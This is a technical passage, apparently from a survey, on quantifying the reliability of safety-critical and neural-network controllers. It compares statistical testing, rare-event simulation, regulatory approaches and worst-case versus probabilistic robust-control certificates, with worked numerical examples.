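Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the same argument for flight software at NASA. Their target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. On average, one test copy would run for over a million years before its first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

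They then asked whether engineers could extrapolate from the bugs they find and fix. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but testers would wait an expected 340,000 years for the 23rd bug to appear. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution.

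Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive input. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes 0.1 seconds, 16 days of testing are enough. At one input per second, the rate at which the InnoCube network acts, the same calculation gives 114,000 years of testing.

Fast simulation now weakens this part of the argument. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 10,000 processors can complete 3 billion flight hours in under two weeks. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very long simulated tests have become feasible, but reply that other doubts then limit the claim, such as whether the test set-up is realistic and whether the program that judges each output is always right. Even small doubts matter when the claimed failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour. For example, a 0.1% chance that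 the simulator omits a condition that causes one failure per million hours adds 10⁻⁹ per hour to the expected failure rate.

They also reject a common reading of their 1993 article, that no one can ever support a claim stronger than about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, so it differs between a few lines of code in a nuclear protection system and air traffic control.

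### What engineers know before the test

One reply to these arguments is that nobody tests a controller in complete ignorance. Littlewood and Strigini examined this reply with Bayesian statistics, which combine a prior belief about the failure rate with the test results. For an observer with almost no prior knowledge, the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

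> t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, this observer gives even odds that the next failure will come within another 1,000 hours. A median time to failure of a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without a failure.

Strong prior knowledge shortens the required test, but then nearly all the confidence comes from the prior. If the engineer needs a median time to failure of a million hours and can test for only 1,000, the prior median in the simplest version of their model must already be 999,000 hours, because the test adds only 1,000.

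The prior could come from the record of a development method. If n earlier products all met the target, and the engineer knows nothing else about the method, the probability that the next one will too is (n+1)/(n+2). Eight successes give 90%. This assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that someone has already solved the original problem of verifying an ultra-high target for each of the old ones.

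In their later article, Littlewood and Strigini put more weight on the probability that the software has no faults at all. Testing can hardly distinguish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ from zero, but over a long service life the difference is large. An engineer who is 99% sure that a controller is faultless can be at least 99% sure that its design will never cause a failure. A worst-case proof is evidence that the controller is faultless, provided the proof's assumptions hold. But Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, so there is little basis for choosing 99% rather than 90%.

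### Multiplying small probabilities

Engineers have long built very reliable hardware from less reliable parts. If two computers fail independently with probability 10⁻⁵ each, both fail with probability 10⁻¹⁰. Separate housings and power supplies make independence plausible for physical faults such as a burnt-out chip.

Independence is much harder to justify for design faults. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote on each output, where each program errs on one input in a million. The vote fails if at least two programs err on the same input. If errors are independent and the programs receive one input per second, the probability of failure is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour.

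Testing can't settle whether the programs fail independently. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer who concluded from this that the failures were independent would estimate the voting system's failure rate at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is hundreds of times too low.

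In less reliable software, where joint failures are common enough to observe, the evidence suggests that failures are not independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million test cases on 27 versions of a program, all written to one specification. Joint failures were so much more frequent than expected under independence that Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level.

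Even without careless copying between teams, versions can fail together because some inputs are harder than others, and a failure by one version suggests that the input is hard. For example, suppose that 1% of scenarios are hard, that each of two controllers fails in a tenth of these, and that neither fails in any other. Each has a true risk of 0.1%, so if their failures were independent, the joint risk would be one in a million. Even if the controllers fail independently within the hard scenarios, the joint risk is 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in 10,000. Two neural networks trained on the same simulator are likely to have this problem, because any scenario missing from the training data is missing for both.

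*Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports clear evidence that using different versions still brings some gain in reliability over a single version. The gain is difficult to quantify well enough for a certificate.

A more cautious way to use redundancy is to rely less on each part. Draft 1991 guidelines for the British nuclear industry, cited by Littlewood and Strigini, do not allow safety-critical software to be credited with a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand. A plant that must be safer than that needs separate safety mechanisms. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* likewise recommends designs with few interacting components, whose joint failures are simple to model. Both approaches still require engineers to justify the assumption that parts fail independently, but this is easier for a network and a mechanical relief valve than for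 two networks.

### Simulating failures on purpose

*Rare-event simulation* reduces the number of runs by making failures more frequent in the simulator and correcting for this afterwards. In *importance sampling*, the engineer draws scenarios from a *proposal distribution* with density g instead of the original distribution with density p. Each failure then counts with the weight p(q)/g(q), and the estimate of the true risk is

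> R̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ 1{f(θ, qᵢ) > 0} · p(qᵢ)/g(qᵢ),

where 1{…} is 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise. If the proposal makes a scenario 1,000 times more likely, its weight is 1/1,000, so the average is still the true risk.

Suppose a controller fails when a gust z exceeds 6, where z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true probability of failure is 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. Importance sampling can estimate it by drawing gusts from a normal distribution with mean 6 instead, so that about half of the simulated runs fail, and weighting each failure by exp(18 − 6z) to correct for the shift. After 10,000 runs, the standard error is 2.6% of the true probability. Ordinary simulation would need about 1.5 trillion runs for the same precision.

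The method can also produce a certificate. Gusts above 6 have weights of at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to values between zero and that limit. For 10,000 runs, the margin at 95% confidence is 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, which gives a bound of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹.

This limit on the weights depends on a strong unstated assumption. If the controller also fails for gusts from the other side, below −5.5, which have a probability of 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, the true risk is about 20 times the estimate. The proposal produces such a gust less than once in 10³⁰ draws, so nothing in the sample would show that these failures were missing. The estimate is still correct on average over all possible samples, but only because one of these draws would carry a weight of at least 10²². The mathematics requires only that g is positive wherever a failure can occur, but in practice g has to reach every way of failing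 often enough for the sample to include it.

Drawing a tenth of the scenarios from the original distribution is a useful precaution because it caps every weight at 10. But if only those draws can reach a particular failure, showing that its probability is below 10⁻⁹ takes 30 billion scenarios in total. Widening the proposal distribution in all directions works for one gust but not for 50 uncertain quantities at once, because nearly every sample then becomes so extreme that its weight is practically zero. Importance sampling is therefore an efficient way to measure failures that the engineer already knows how to provoke, but it is much less useful for ruling out unknown failures, which are usually the bigger worry with a neural network.

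*Splitting* needs no proposal distribution. The simulator starts many runs, keeps the 10% that come closest to failure, and restarts copies of them with fresh random disturbances. Nine stages, each reached by one run in ten, take the estimate down to a probability of 10⁻⁹. With 1,000 runs per stage, the standard error is around 30% of the estimate under ideal conditions. The method needs a reliable measure of closeness to failure. If a network flies perfectly until one particular camera image makes it turn the wrong way, no run looks closer to failure than the others beforehand, so there is no basis for choosing which runs to copy.

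Both methods also depend on the far tail of the scenario distribution, which has hardly any data. If the standard deviation of the gusts is 10% higher than the engineer assumed, the probability of exceeding 6 is 25 times as high as calculated, and better sampling doesn't correct this error.

### What regulators ask of neural networks

The FAA's rule covers any equipment or system installed on the aeroplane, with a few exceptions, none of them for software or machine learning. A network whose mistakes could cause a crash therefore has to meet the same requirement as other equipment. But aviation authorities don't ask for a measured failure rate for software. Littlewood and Strigini quote the airborne software standard, DO-178, which prescribes development practices and sets no numerical limit for software errors, because no available method gives results that deserve enough confidence. Littlewood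 and Strigini summarise this position as requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting a method that can't demonstrate it.

Standards outside aviation have the same tension. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, but another part of the standard states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

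Development practices for ordinary software rely on tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. In a trained network, no particular weight implements a particular requirement, so regulators have needed another approach. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began in 2020 with a joint study with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* examined challenges such as providing performance guarantees, according to EASA's report on a follow-up project.

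Generalisation bounds based on the union bound are already vacuous for a network with 10,000 weights. A held-out test gives a much tighter bound, but the risk still accumulates with repeated use. If a network makes no errors on a million independent test images, its error probability is at most 3 × 10⁻⁶ per image at 95% confidence. A landing system that processes ten images a second processes 36,000 in an hour, so this bound allows about a 10% chance of at least one error per hour. The system can ignore isolated errors by comparing successive images, but a tighter bound then requires a justified assumption about how errors in successive images depend on one another.

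EASA's later concept papers set objectives for learned components, but further research is needed to find efficient, practicable ways to meet some of them. EASA started a project called MLEAP to recommend methods and tools. In the United States, the FAA and Daedalean published a joint report in 2022 on a neural network that guides small aircraft to a runway. According to Daedalean, one aim was to find out whether the development process from the European studies could satisfy the FAA's intent.

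Formal rules are at an earlier stage. In 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the specifications cover systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that collaborate with them (Level 2). A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. Level 2 includes systems that make decisions automatically under human oversight, but a learned controller that flies without it would fall outside both levels.

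## When a worst-case design is the riskier one

A worst-case guarantee rules out failure only inside the uncertainty set, so the absence of an ε does not mean zero risk. The true risk can be as high as the probability that the real plant lies outside the set, and engineers can complete the proof without estimating that probability. Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007) argue in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* that this unstated risk can exceed the risk that engineers explicitly accept in a probabilistic design.

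### The argument

In a worst-case design, someone has to choose the uncertainty set. For example, when a tank drains through an outlet, the outflow is proportional to the square root of the level H, so a small deviation from a steady level dies out at a rate proportional to 1/√H. Depending on the level, this rate can take any positive value. No bounded interval covers all of these values, so the engineer has to leave some levels out. Here the omission is probably harmless, because an almost empty tank settles faster by itself.

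It is less harmless for the plant

> ẋ = px + qu,

where p is the rate at which a deviation grows by itself and q is the strength of the actuator. If p is positive and q is close to zero, the controller can hardly influence the plant, and any fixed controller fails. To get a robust solution at all, the engineer must exclude values of q near zero, whether or not they can occur. The "worst case" may then be only "the worst-case that we can afford to consider", as Chen and colleagues put it.

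For any robust controller, some plant outside the set it was designed for makes the closed loop unstable. This theorem covers linear plants with one input and one output whose coefficients can vary separately. The loop is stable if all roots of its characteristic polynomial have negative real parts. The polynomial is then a product of factors s + r and s² + cs + d with positive r, c and d, so all its coefficients are positive. For each coefficient α in the plant's denominator, one of these coefficients has the form α + ξ, where ξ doesn't depend on α. If α falls to −ξ or below while everything else stays fixed, the loop becomes unstable because that coefficient is no longer positive. A similar argument applies to the coefficients in the plant's numerator. Since the controller stabilises every plant in the set, the destabilising value must lie outside it.

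The theorem is weaker than it may seem, because it applies to any fixed controller, including one from a probabilistic design, and the destabilising value may be physically impossible, such as a negative mass. Chen and colleagues also state that the region of stabilised plants must be bounded. This is wrong for the plant above, since a controller that stabilises it at p = −10 may also stabilise it at every lower p. The proof only requires the region to end in at least one direction.

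What matters for a decision is how much probability lies beyond the set and how often each controller fails there:

> worst-case design: R = Pr(outside) × Pr(failure, if outside)
>
> probabilistic design: R = Pr(outside) × Pr(failure, if outside) + Pr(inside) × Pr(failure, if inside)

The probabilistic design can also fail inside the set, so it can be safer only if it fails less often outside. Chen and colleagues expect this to be common, because the designer of a worst-case controller puts all the effort into the set. That is plausible, but they don't prove it.

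### Two controllers for one plant

Their example uses the plant above, with independent, normally distributed parameters p (mean −10, standard deviation 10) and q (mean 20, standard deviation 5). The uncertainty set is a box of radius 17 around the means, so p ranges from −27 to 7 and q from 3 to 37.

Controller A has the transfer function 30/(s + 10), which amounts to a gain of 3 behind a filter with a time constant of 0.1 seconds. Controller B is a constant gain of 2, or u = −2x. The characteristic polynomials are

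> A: s² + (10 − p)s + 30q − 10p
>
> B: s + 2q − p

A therefore stabilises the plant if p < 10 and p < 3q, and B does so if p < 2q. The most difficult corner of the box is p = 7, q = 3. A stabilises the plant there, since 7 is below both 10 and 9, so it has a worst-case guarantee for the whole box. B does not, since 7 is above 6. The plants that B fails to stabilise form a small triangle in that corner, covering 0.02% of the box's area.

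The ranking reverses under the normal distribution. A fails whenever p reaches 10, which is two standard deviations above p's mean, and A's total failure probability is 2.3%. B fails when 2q − p is zero or less. This quantity has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 14.1, so zero is 3.5 standard deviations below the mean, and B's failure probability is 0.02%. A, the worst-case design, is therefore 112 times as likely to fail as B.

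The box covers 91% of the plants. Within it, B fails for fewer than one plant in a million, because the triangle lies in a corner where the normal distribution has almost no probability. Outside the box, A fails for about 25% of plants and B for 0.2%. B's overall failure rate is therefore about 0.02%, which matches the triangle's share of the area only by coincidence. Choosing A avoids B's rare failures inside the box but raises the overall failure rate to one in 44.

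A can remain the riskier choice even when the engineer is unsure of the distribution. Suppose the engineer thinks the true distribution may be the same normal distribution cut off at the edges of the box, in which case A never fails. A would be safer only if the engineer were more than 99.99% sure of the cut-off.

A larger box doesn't necessarily help either. In a second example from Chen and colleagues, the box covers 99% of the plants, but the worst-case controller still fails with probability 0.6%, about 22,000 times as often as the other controller.

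### How much the example proves

Chen and colleagues selected these controllers to make their point. A stabilises every box with a radius up to 17.5, and B does so up to 16.7. The chosen radius of 17 therefore lies in the narrow range where only A has a guarantee. At a radius of 16.5, both would count as worst-case designs.

The shape of the box matters more than its radius. The box is equally wide in both parameters, but p varies twice as much as q, so it extends 1.7 standard deviations in p and 3.4 in q. It therefore barely covers p, the parameter that causes A to fail. The table lists each controller's largest stabilised box, measured both ways, and adds a third controller with a constant gain of 8.

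| Controller | Largest box, same width in p and q | Largest box, in standard deviations | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 30/(s + 10) | 17.5 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| B: gain 2 | 16.7 | 2.5 | 0.02% |
| Gain 8 | 18.9 | 3.4 | 0.002% |

If the box is scaled to the standard deviations, the worst-case margins rank all three controllers in the same order as the failure probabilities, and they also give the right order in the second example. The problem is therefore the choice of set rather than worst-case design itself, and Chen and colleagues say something similar about modelling. But an engineer needs to know something about the distribution to scale the box.

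A gain of 8 has both the lowest failure probability of any constant gain and a worst-case guarantee for the original box, so the designer doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of safety here. An engineer might still avoid such a high gain because it amplifies sensor noise, which the example leaves out.

The failure probabilities in the example come from a known distribution instead of a sample, so the example also doesn't test statistical certificates. With 300 independent draws from the true distribution, A would almost certainly fail at least once, since its chance of passing them all is 0.1%. But 300 uniform draws from the box would never reveal a failure of A, and would miss B's triangle 94% of the time. Sampling only from the assumed set can't detect failures outside it, and neither can a proof that covers only that set.

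A fairer comparison would use controllers that engineers had designed for the same task. In *Robustness of solutions to a benchmark control problem*, Stengel and Marrison evaluated ten such controllers for a problem from the 1990 American Control Conference, designed using several methods, including H∞ optimisation and game theory. They measured the robustness of each controller by randomly varying the parameters.

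### Working without a known distribution

Several researchers have tried to avoid relying on an exact distribution. In *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Bai, Tempo and Fu asked which distribution makes an estimated failure probability meaningful, and used two worst-case criteria to justify the uniform distribution. In *Probabilistic robustness*, Zhang, Lagoa and Barmish (1998) assumed only that the distribution is symmetric and that large deviations are no more likely than small ones.

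This weaker assumption is useful because any such distribution whose density depends only on the radius is a mixture of uniform distributions on boxes of different sizes. The failure probability is then an average of the fractions of those boxes where the controller fails, so it can't exceed the largest fraction. For controller B and deviations up to radius 17, the bound is 0.02%. The density of the example's normal distribution doesn't depend only on the radius, because p and q have different spreads.

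Barmish and Lagoa's *The uniform distribution* considers parameters that exceed the classical bounds, and compares the added risk with the added tolerance. Accepting a failing share of 1% raises B's permitted radius from 16.7 to 19.2. But the failing share is 15% at radius 34, and it approaches 50% as the radius grows without limit. The engineer therefore still has to choose a bounded set that limits how far the parameters can stray.

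Chen and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, recommend plotting the stabilised share against the radius instead of relying on a single margin. In their example, which uses the plant and controllers of the second case above, the worst-case controller stabilises every plant up to radius 49.6 and its rival only up to 46.4. But at radius 51 the worst-case controller fails for 1.9% of the box and its rival for 1.3%, and at radius 100 the shares are 44% and 25%.

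Such a curve takes little computation. The program draws plants from the largest box first and reuses each result for every smaller box that also contains the plant. With two parameters and a tenfold range of radii, the expected number of simulations is less than 5.7 times the number for a single radius, however many radii the engineer plots. But the curve doesn't show which radii are likely, and Chen and colleagues concede that designers generally don't know how much probability a given box covers.

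### A matrix-inequality design that breaks down

A worst-case method can also be so conservative that it produces no controller. Paccagnan and colleagues compared Pick-to-Learn with a standard robust design that requires quadratic stability, meaning that a single Lyapunov matrix P proves stability for all plants. The goal was a low H₂ norm, which measures the average response to white noise.

The two test plants come from a public library. DIS5 is a system of interconnected parts, and HE1 describes the longitudinal motion of a helicopter. Each uncertain matrix entry with nominal value e was drawn uniformly from the interval between e/s and es, independently of the others. At s = 1 the entries don't vary, and at s = 1.35 an entry can be up to 26% below or 35% above its nominal size. Each dataset contained N = 10,000 sampled plants.

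The standard method uses a single P so that the design problem can be made convex. The inequalities contain the product KP, and because the feedback gain K and the matrix P are both unknown, this product makes the problem non-convex. With one P, the engineer can solve a convex problem for P and F = KP, then recover K = FP⁻¹. With a separate matrix for each plant, the same substitution would generally give a different K for each plant, but the controller can have only one.

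Pick-to-Learn designs K using only the plants on its short training list, which keeps the computation small enough to use separate matrices and a non-convex solver. The certificate remains valid even if the solver stops at a poor solution, because the algorithm then computes the H₂ norm directly for every other sampled plant.

As s grew, the standard design performed increasingly worse than Pick-to-Learn. Eventually no K and common P satisfied the inequalities for all sampled plants, so the standard design returned no usable controller. Pick-to-Learn's controller kept the H₂ norm well below 1 throughout. The curves show the norm on one new plant for each s, but Paccagnan and colleagues report the same behaviour for other draws. They then examined DIS5 with 1,000 separate datasets at s = 1.35, where the standard design no longer works. They compared each risk bound with the failure rate on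 20,000 new plants and found the bounds informative.

However, both methods used the same 10,000 sampled plants, so the standard method had no complete worst-case guarantee for the intervals either. The experiment mainly compares using one Lyapunov matrix with using many. Paccagnan and colleagues also state that they chose the variations to stress the standard method. Another worst-case method that let P depend on the plant might have lasted longer.

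The result still matters for worst-case design with a common P. A full guarantee would require the inequalities to hold at every corner of the intervals. Each sampled plant is a weighted average of the corners, so this condition is at least as strict as the one in the experiment and would have failed at the same s or earlier. The full problem may also be too large to solve, since 20 uncertain entries give more than a million corners. *On computational issues for stability analysis of LPV systems* (2018) notes that a large number of corners can prevent a solver from finding a common P even when one exists.

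### What the single matrix covers

Where the standard design succeeds, it provides more than the sampled certificate. A common P for a few corner plants also covers all their weighted averages, even if the weights change during a run, and here the sampled plants take the place of the corners. If Aᵢ is the closed-loop matrix of sampled plant i and wᵢ(t) its weight at time t, the rate of change of xᵀPx is

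> Σᵢ wᵢ(t) xᵀ(AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ)x.

Because P works for each sampled plant, every term is negative or zero and at least one is negative, so xᵀPx still falls. The guarantee therefore covers all weighted averages of the sampled plants, known as their *convex hull*, however the plant moves within that set. *A Common Lyapunov Matrix Approach to the Exponential Stability* (2026) uses the same property for systems whose parameters change over time. The H₂ bound also extends to every constant plant in the hull because the uncertain matrices enter the inequalities linearly.

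In the aircraft controller of Carè and colleagues, for example, the inequality also makes xᵀPx fall at least as fast as cost accumulates, so the total cost can't exceed the starting value of xᵀPx, 12.04. The statistical certificate allows up to 1.53% of new aircraft to violate the inequality. But for any aircraft whose model lies in the hull of the 2,000 sampled models, the cost limit is certain, even if the coefficients change during the manoeuvre.

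Pick-to-Learn's separate matrices don't imply anything similar. The two plants from the discussion of quadratic stability, which turn (x₁, x₂) into (2x₂, 0) and (0, 2x₁), are each stable. The plant halfway between them swaps x₁ and x₂ at every step, so a nonzero state never decays to zero. A certificate from sampled plants bounds the probability of drawing a bad plant, but it doesn't rule out a bad plant between two good ones. It covers changing parameters only if the scenarios include the changes.

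This extra coverage explains much of the conservatism. A common P has to work even for instantaneous parameter changes, which many real plants never undergo. *Stability analysis of LPV systems with piecewise differentiable parameters* (2017) gives stability conditions that depend on the minimum time between parameter jumps. As that time shrinks to zero, the condition becomes quadratic stability with a single P, and as it grows without limit, each constant plant may have its own matrix. An engineer who knows that a payload changes only between flights can therefore use a weaker condition than a common P.

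The hull also leaves out part of the intervals, because random draws rarely come close to a corner. If 14 entries vary independently, even the closest of 10,000 sampled plants typically differs from a given corner by more than a fifth of the range, averaged over the entries. Plants inside the intervals but outside the hull have only statistical protection.

### A wrong set or a wrong distribution

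The two-controller example can also show what happens when the engineer's assumptions are wrong. The table gives failure probabilities for the original controllers and the constant gain of 8.

| Actual conditions | A: 30/(s + 10) | B: gain 2 | Gain 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution as assumed | 2.3% | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| Both standard deviations 50% larger | 9% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Every plant has p = 6.9, q = 3.1 (inside the box) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
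| Every plant has p = 11, q = 20 (outside the box) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| As assumed, but the actuator has a lag of 0.1 seconds | about 40% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

A worst-case guarantee holds however wrong the assumed distribution is, as long as the plants stay in the set. So A still works if a bad production batch puts every plant near the most difficult corner, or if an opponent chooses the plant from the set. But the guarantee doesn't extend beyond the set, and A fails at p = 7.5 and q = 2.5, only half a unit past the corner of its box in each parameter.

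A statistical certificate needs no sharp boundary, because if the sampling distribution includes plants with p above 10, their failures count towards the bound in proportion to their probability. But the bound is only as accurate as those probabilities. If the standard deviations are 50% larger than assumed, B's risk is about 45 times the original figure, though still lower than A's. B fails every time on a bad batch from the wrong corner.

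The worst-case design is the safer choice when physics or inspection enforces the parameter limits, such as when a factory measures every part and rejects those outside tolerance. It is also safer when parameters change during a run or someone can choose them. If the limits are guesses and the engineer has many independent measurements of plants like those in service, the statistical certificate is better supported.

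Neither approach protects against an error in the structure of the model. An actuator lag of 0.1 seconds turns controller B into 20/(s + 10), which fails whenever p reaches 10, just as A did without the lag. B's risk rises from 0.02% to 2.3% even though the distribution of p and q was correct. A now has two lags in series and loses stability on many plants well inside the box its stability proof covered.

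## Combining statistical estimates with worst-case proofs

A worst-case proof needs an uncertainty set, and if an engineer guesses the set, it may not contain the real plant. A statistical certificate doesn't need the set, but it allows some runs to fail. Several groups combine the two by estimating from data what they can't prove and proving the rest. The final guarantee depends on which parts they estimate.

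### Learning the uncertainty set

A simple example is the plant x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t), where a is a fixed but unknown number and w is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The engineer starts the plant at x = 1 with u = 0, records the next state, which equals a plus noise, and does this 100 times. The average of the readings has a standard deviation of 0.05, so with 95% confidence it lies within 0.1 of a. If the average is 1.5, the uncertainty set runs from 1.4 to 1.6. The controller u = −1.5x then removes at least 90% of any existing deviation from zero at each step, for every plant in the set.

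The 1/√N rate applies here too, but to the model error instead of the failure probability. With a quarter of the readings, the set would be twice as wide. The confidence level reflects only the randomness in the readings. If the set contains a, the guarantee holds in every run, even if the runs in service are nothing like the experiment.

If the set misses a, the device may misbehave in every run. A manufacturer who repeats the experiment for each device can expect up to 5% of the devices to have a wrong set, so here δ does limit the share of devices without a valid guarantee. Reducing δ to 10⁻⁶ widens the set from 0.1 to 0.25 on each side of the average, but the controller still removes at least 75% of the deviation at each step.

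In 2017, Sarah Dean and colleagues published a method of this kind for the linear-quadratic regulator, the version of LQG control in which the controller measures the state exactly. They estimate the plant's matrices by least squares from N independent experiments and bound the estimation error, which shrinks as 1/√N. They then design one controller for all plants within that bound.

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Learning-enhanced robust controller synthesis with rigorous statistical and control-theoretic guarantees*, learn an unknown curve instead of a few numbers. Their plant is linear except for one component whose output φ(x) depends on its input x in an unknown way, such as a valve whose flow isn't proportional to its setting. They measure φ at N inputs with some noise and fit the data by Gaussian process regression. This method returns an estimate μ(x) and a spread s(x), which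 is small near the measured inputs. Under their assumptions, with probability at least 1−δ,

> |φ(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β s(x) for every x at once.

The factor β grows with the noise level, the required confidence and a constant B, which is an upper bound on the norm of φ. This norm measures how sharply the curve can bend.

The next step is to find the narrowest pair of straight lines through the origin that enclose this whole band. The proof then covers every curve between the lines, and a robust design method produces a controller for all of these curves.

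Fiedler and colleagues tested this on a model of a distillation column in which the unknown curve appears in two places. The last column of the table gives an upper bound on the worst amplification from the reference signals to the weighted tracking error and control effort, so lower is better.

| Knowledge of the curve | Slopes of the enclosing lines | Guaranteed amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge only | −0.9 to 0.9 | 10.56 |
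| 50 noisy measurements, δ = 0.001 | −0.246 to 0.548 | 3.16 |
| True curve | −0.057 to 0.358 | – |

Fifty measurements improved the guaranteed performance by a factor of more than three, although the learned range of slopes was still nearly twice as wide as the true one. With up to 300 measurements, the range narrowed and the guarantee improved further.

The final statement is that, with probability at least 99.9%, the controller stabilises the true plant and keeps the amplification at or below 3.16. Fiedler and colleagues contrast this with the scenario approach, where the probability refers to plants that the algorithm draws at random. Their setting has one true plant, and the inputs used for measurement don't have to resemble those in service. The learned set therefore remains valid if the reference signals change, but not if the plant itself changes, for example through valve wear.

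The weak point is B, which, like the Lipschitz constant in the proofs from sampled states, can't come from the measurements alone because they could miss a narrow spike. In the experiment, Fiedler and colleagues set B to twice the true norm, which they could calculate only because they had constructed the curve. The learned slopes are also valid only for inputs between −1 and 1, so a separate proof has to show that the closed loop stays in that range. Fiedler and colleagues say that robust control can provide this proof, but they leave out the details.

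An engineer who doubts B could fall back on the prior knowledge by also requiring stability, but no particular performance, for every curve with slopes between −0.9 and 0.9. Stability would then not depend on the measurements, and only the performance figure would hold with confidence 1−δ. The extra requirement might make that figure worse than 3.16.

### Imitating a controller that tolerates errors

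At each step, model predictive control plans a sequence of future commands and applies only the first. It handles limits on states and actuators well, but solving an optimisation problem at every step can take too long. *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018) replaces the optimisation with a neural network.

In one approach, engineers first design a predictive controller that provably works even if every command is off by up to η. The planned states must keep a distance from the limits that grows along the plan, to leave room for such errors. The engineers then solve the planning problem at many states and train a network to imitate the solutions. If the network's command is always within η of the predictive controller's, the proof also covers the network.

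Proving that the network stays within η of the predictive controller at every state would be difficult, so the method tests this on sampled runs. Each run starts from a random state and continues until it reaches a small set around the target, where a simple linear controller provably takes over. The run passes if the network stays within η at every state along the way. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a lower bound on the probability that a new run passes.

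Their example is a chemical reactor with two states, which must both stay within 0.2 of an unstable operating point. The coolant flow can range from 0 to 2, and the tolerance η is 0.0051. By their formula, even this small tolerance reduces the limit on the planned states from 0.2 to about 0.145 near the end of the 180-step plan, and a tolerance four times as large would leave no room at all. An older robust design would have allowed an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no network could achieve.

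Hertneck and colleagues trained the network on 1.6 million states. Of 34,980 test runs, 99.87% passed. This certifies with 99% confidence (δ = 0.01) that at least 99% of runs from random starting states are stable and stay within the limits. The network computes a command in 3 milliseconds, while the predictive controller took 0.71 seconds on average, too slow for a reactor that needs a new command every 0.1 seconds. The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a desktop computer.

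About 45 of the runs failed, so the exact binomial bound would have given a failure probability of at most 0.18% instead of 1%. With that bound, just over 1,000 runs with no more than three failures would have been enough to certify 1%.

The procedure also keeps adding test runs until the certificate passes, without dividing δ among the attempts. This weakens the stated confidence but hardly matters for the reactor. Even at δ = 10⁻⁶ the exact bound is 0.25%, so the 99% claim would still hold after 10,000 checks of the data.

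An engineer could also count the simulated runs that violate a limit. A run that reaches the final set without a violation is safe whether or not the network matched the predictive controller, so this test never rejects a safe run. The robust design is still useful because it makes small imitation errors harmless, so training is more likely to succeed. The final set is useful in either test because its proof extends the safety result of a finite simulation to unlimited time.

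If someone proved that the network meets the tolerance η at every state, for example with the verified bounds used to train certificate functions, the guarantee would hold in the worst case. A guarantee based on sampled runs doesn't even cover extra disturbances smaller than η, because a disturbance can push the reactor into states where nobody has compared the two controllers.

### Proving stability and sampling the cost

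Stability and cost can also be treated separately. In *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025) use a controller that is stable for every choice of network weights, so only the cost depends on the data.

The method requires a plant that is already stable, if necessary with the help of a simple controller, and an exact model of it. One of their test plants is

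> x(t) = 0.8 x(t−1) + 0.1 u(t−1) + w(t).

The controller first works out the disturbance by subtracting the model's prediction from the measured state:

> ŵ(t) = x(t) − 0.8 x(t−1) − 0.1 u(t−1).

The controller then feeds ŵ into a network M, whose output is the command u. If the model is exact, ŵ equals w, so the commands depend only on outside disturbances. The controller can't influence these disturbances, so errors can't grow by feeding back through the loop.

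If M has a gain of g, the size of u is at most g times the size of w. The size of the state is then at most (1 + 0.1g)/(1 − 0.8) times the size of w, which is finite for every g. Some network architectures have a finite gain whatever their weights, so ordinary gradient descent can train them without a stability constraint. Every stabilising controller for such a plant can take this form. Boroujeni and colleagues trained a controller with about 10,000 parameters this way, and they put the practical limit of common stability verification methods at around 100 parameters.

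The construction also tolerates some model error if the engineer limits g. If the true coefficient is 0.85 instead of 0.8, ŵ contains an extra term 0.05x(t−1), and errors can again feed back through the loop. By the small-gain theorem, the loop remains stable if 0.05 × 5(1 + 0.1g) < 1, or g < 30. Boroujeni and colleagues assume an exact model and don't include such a margin, while Donti and colleagues' projection layer covers a whole uncertainty set.

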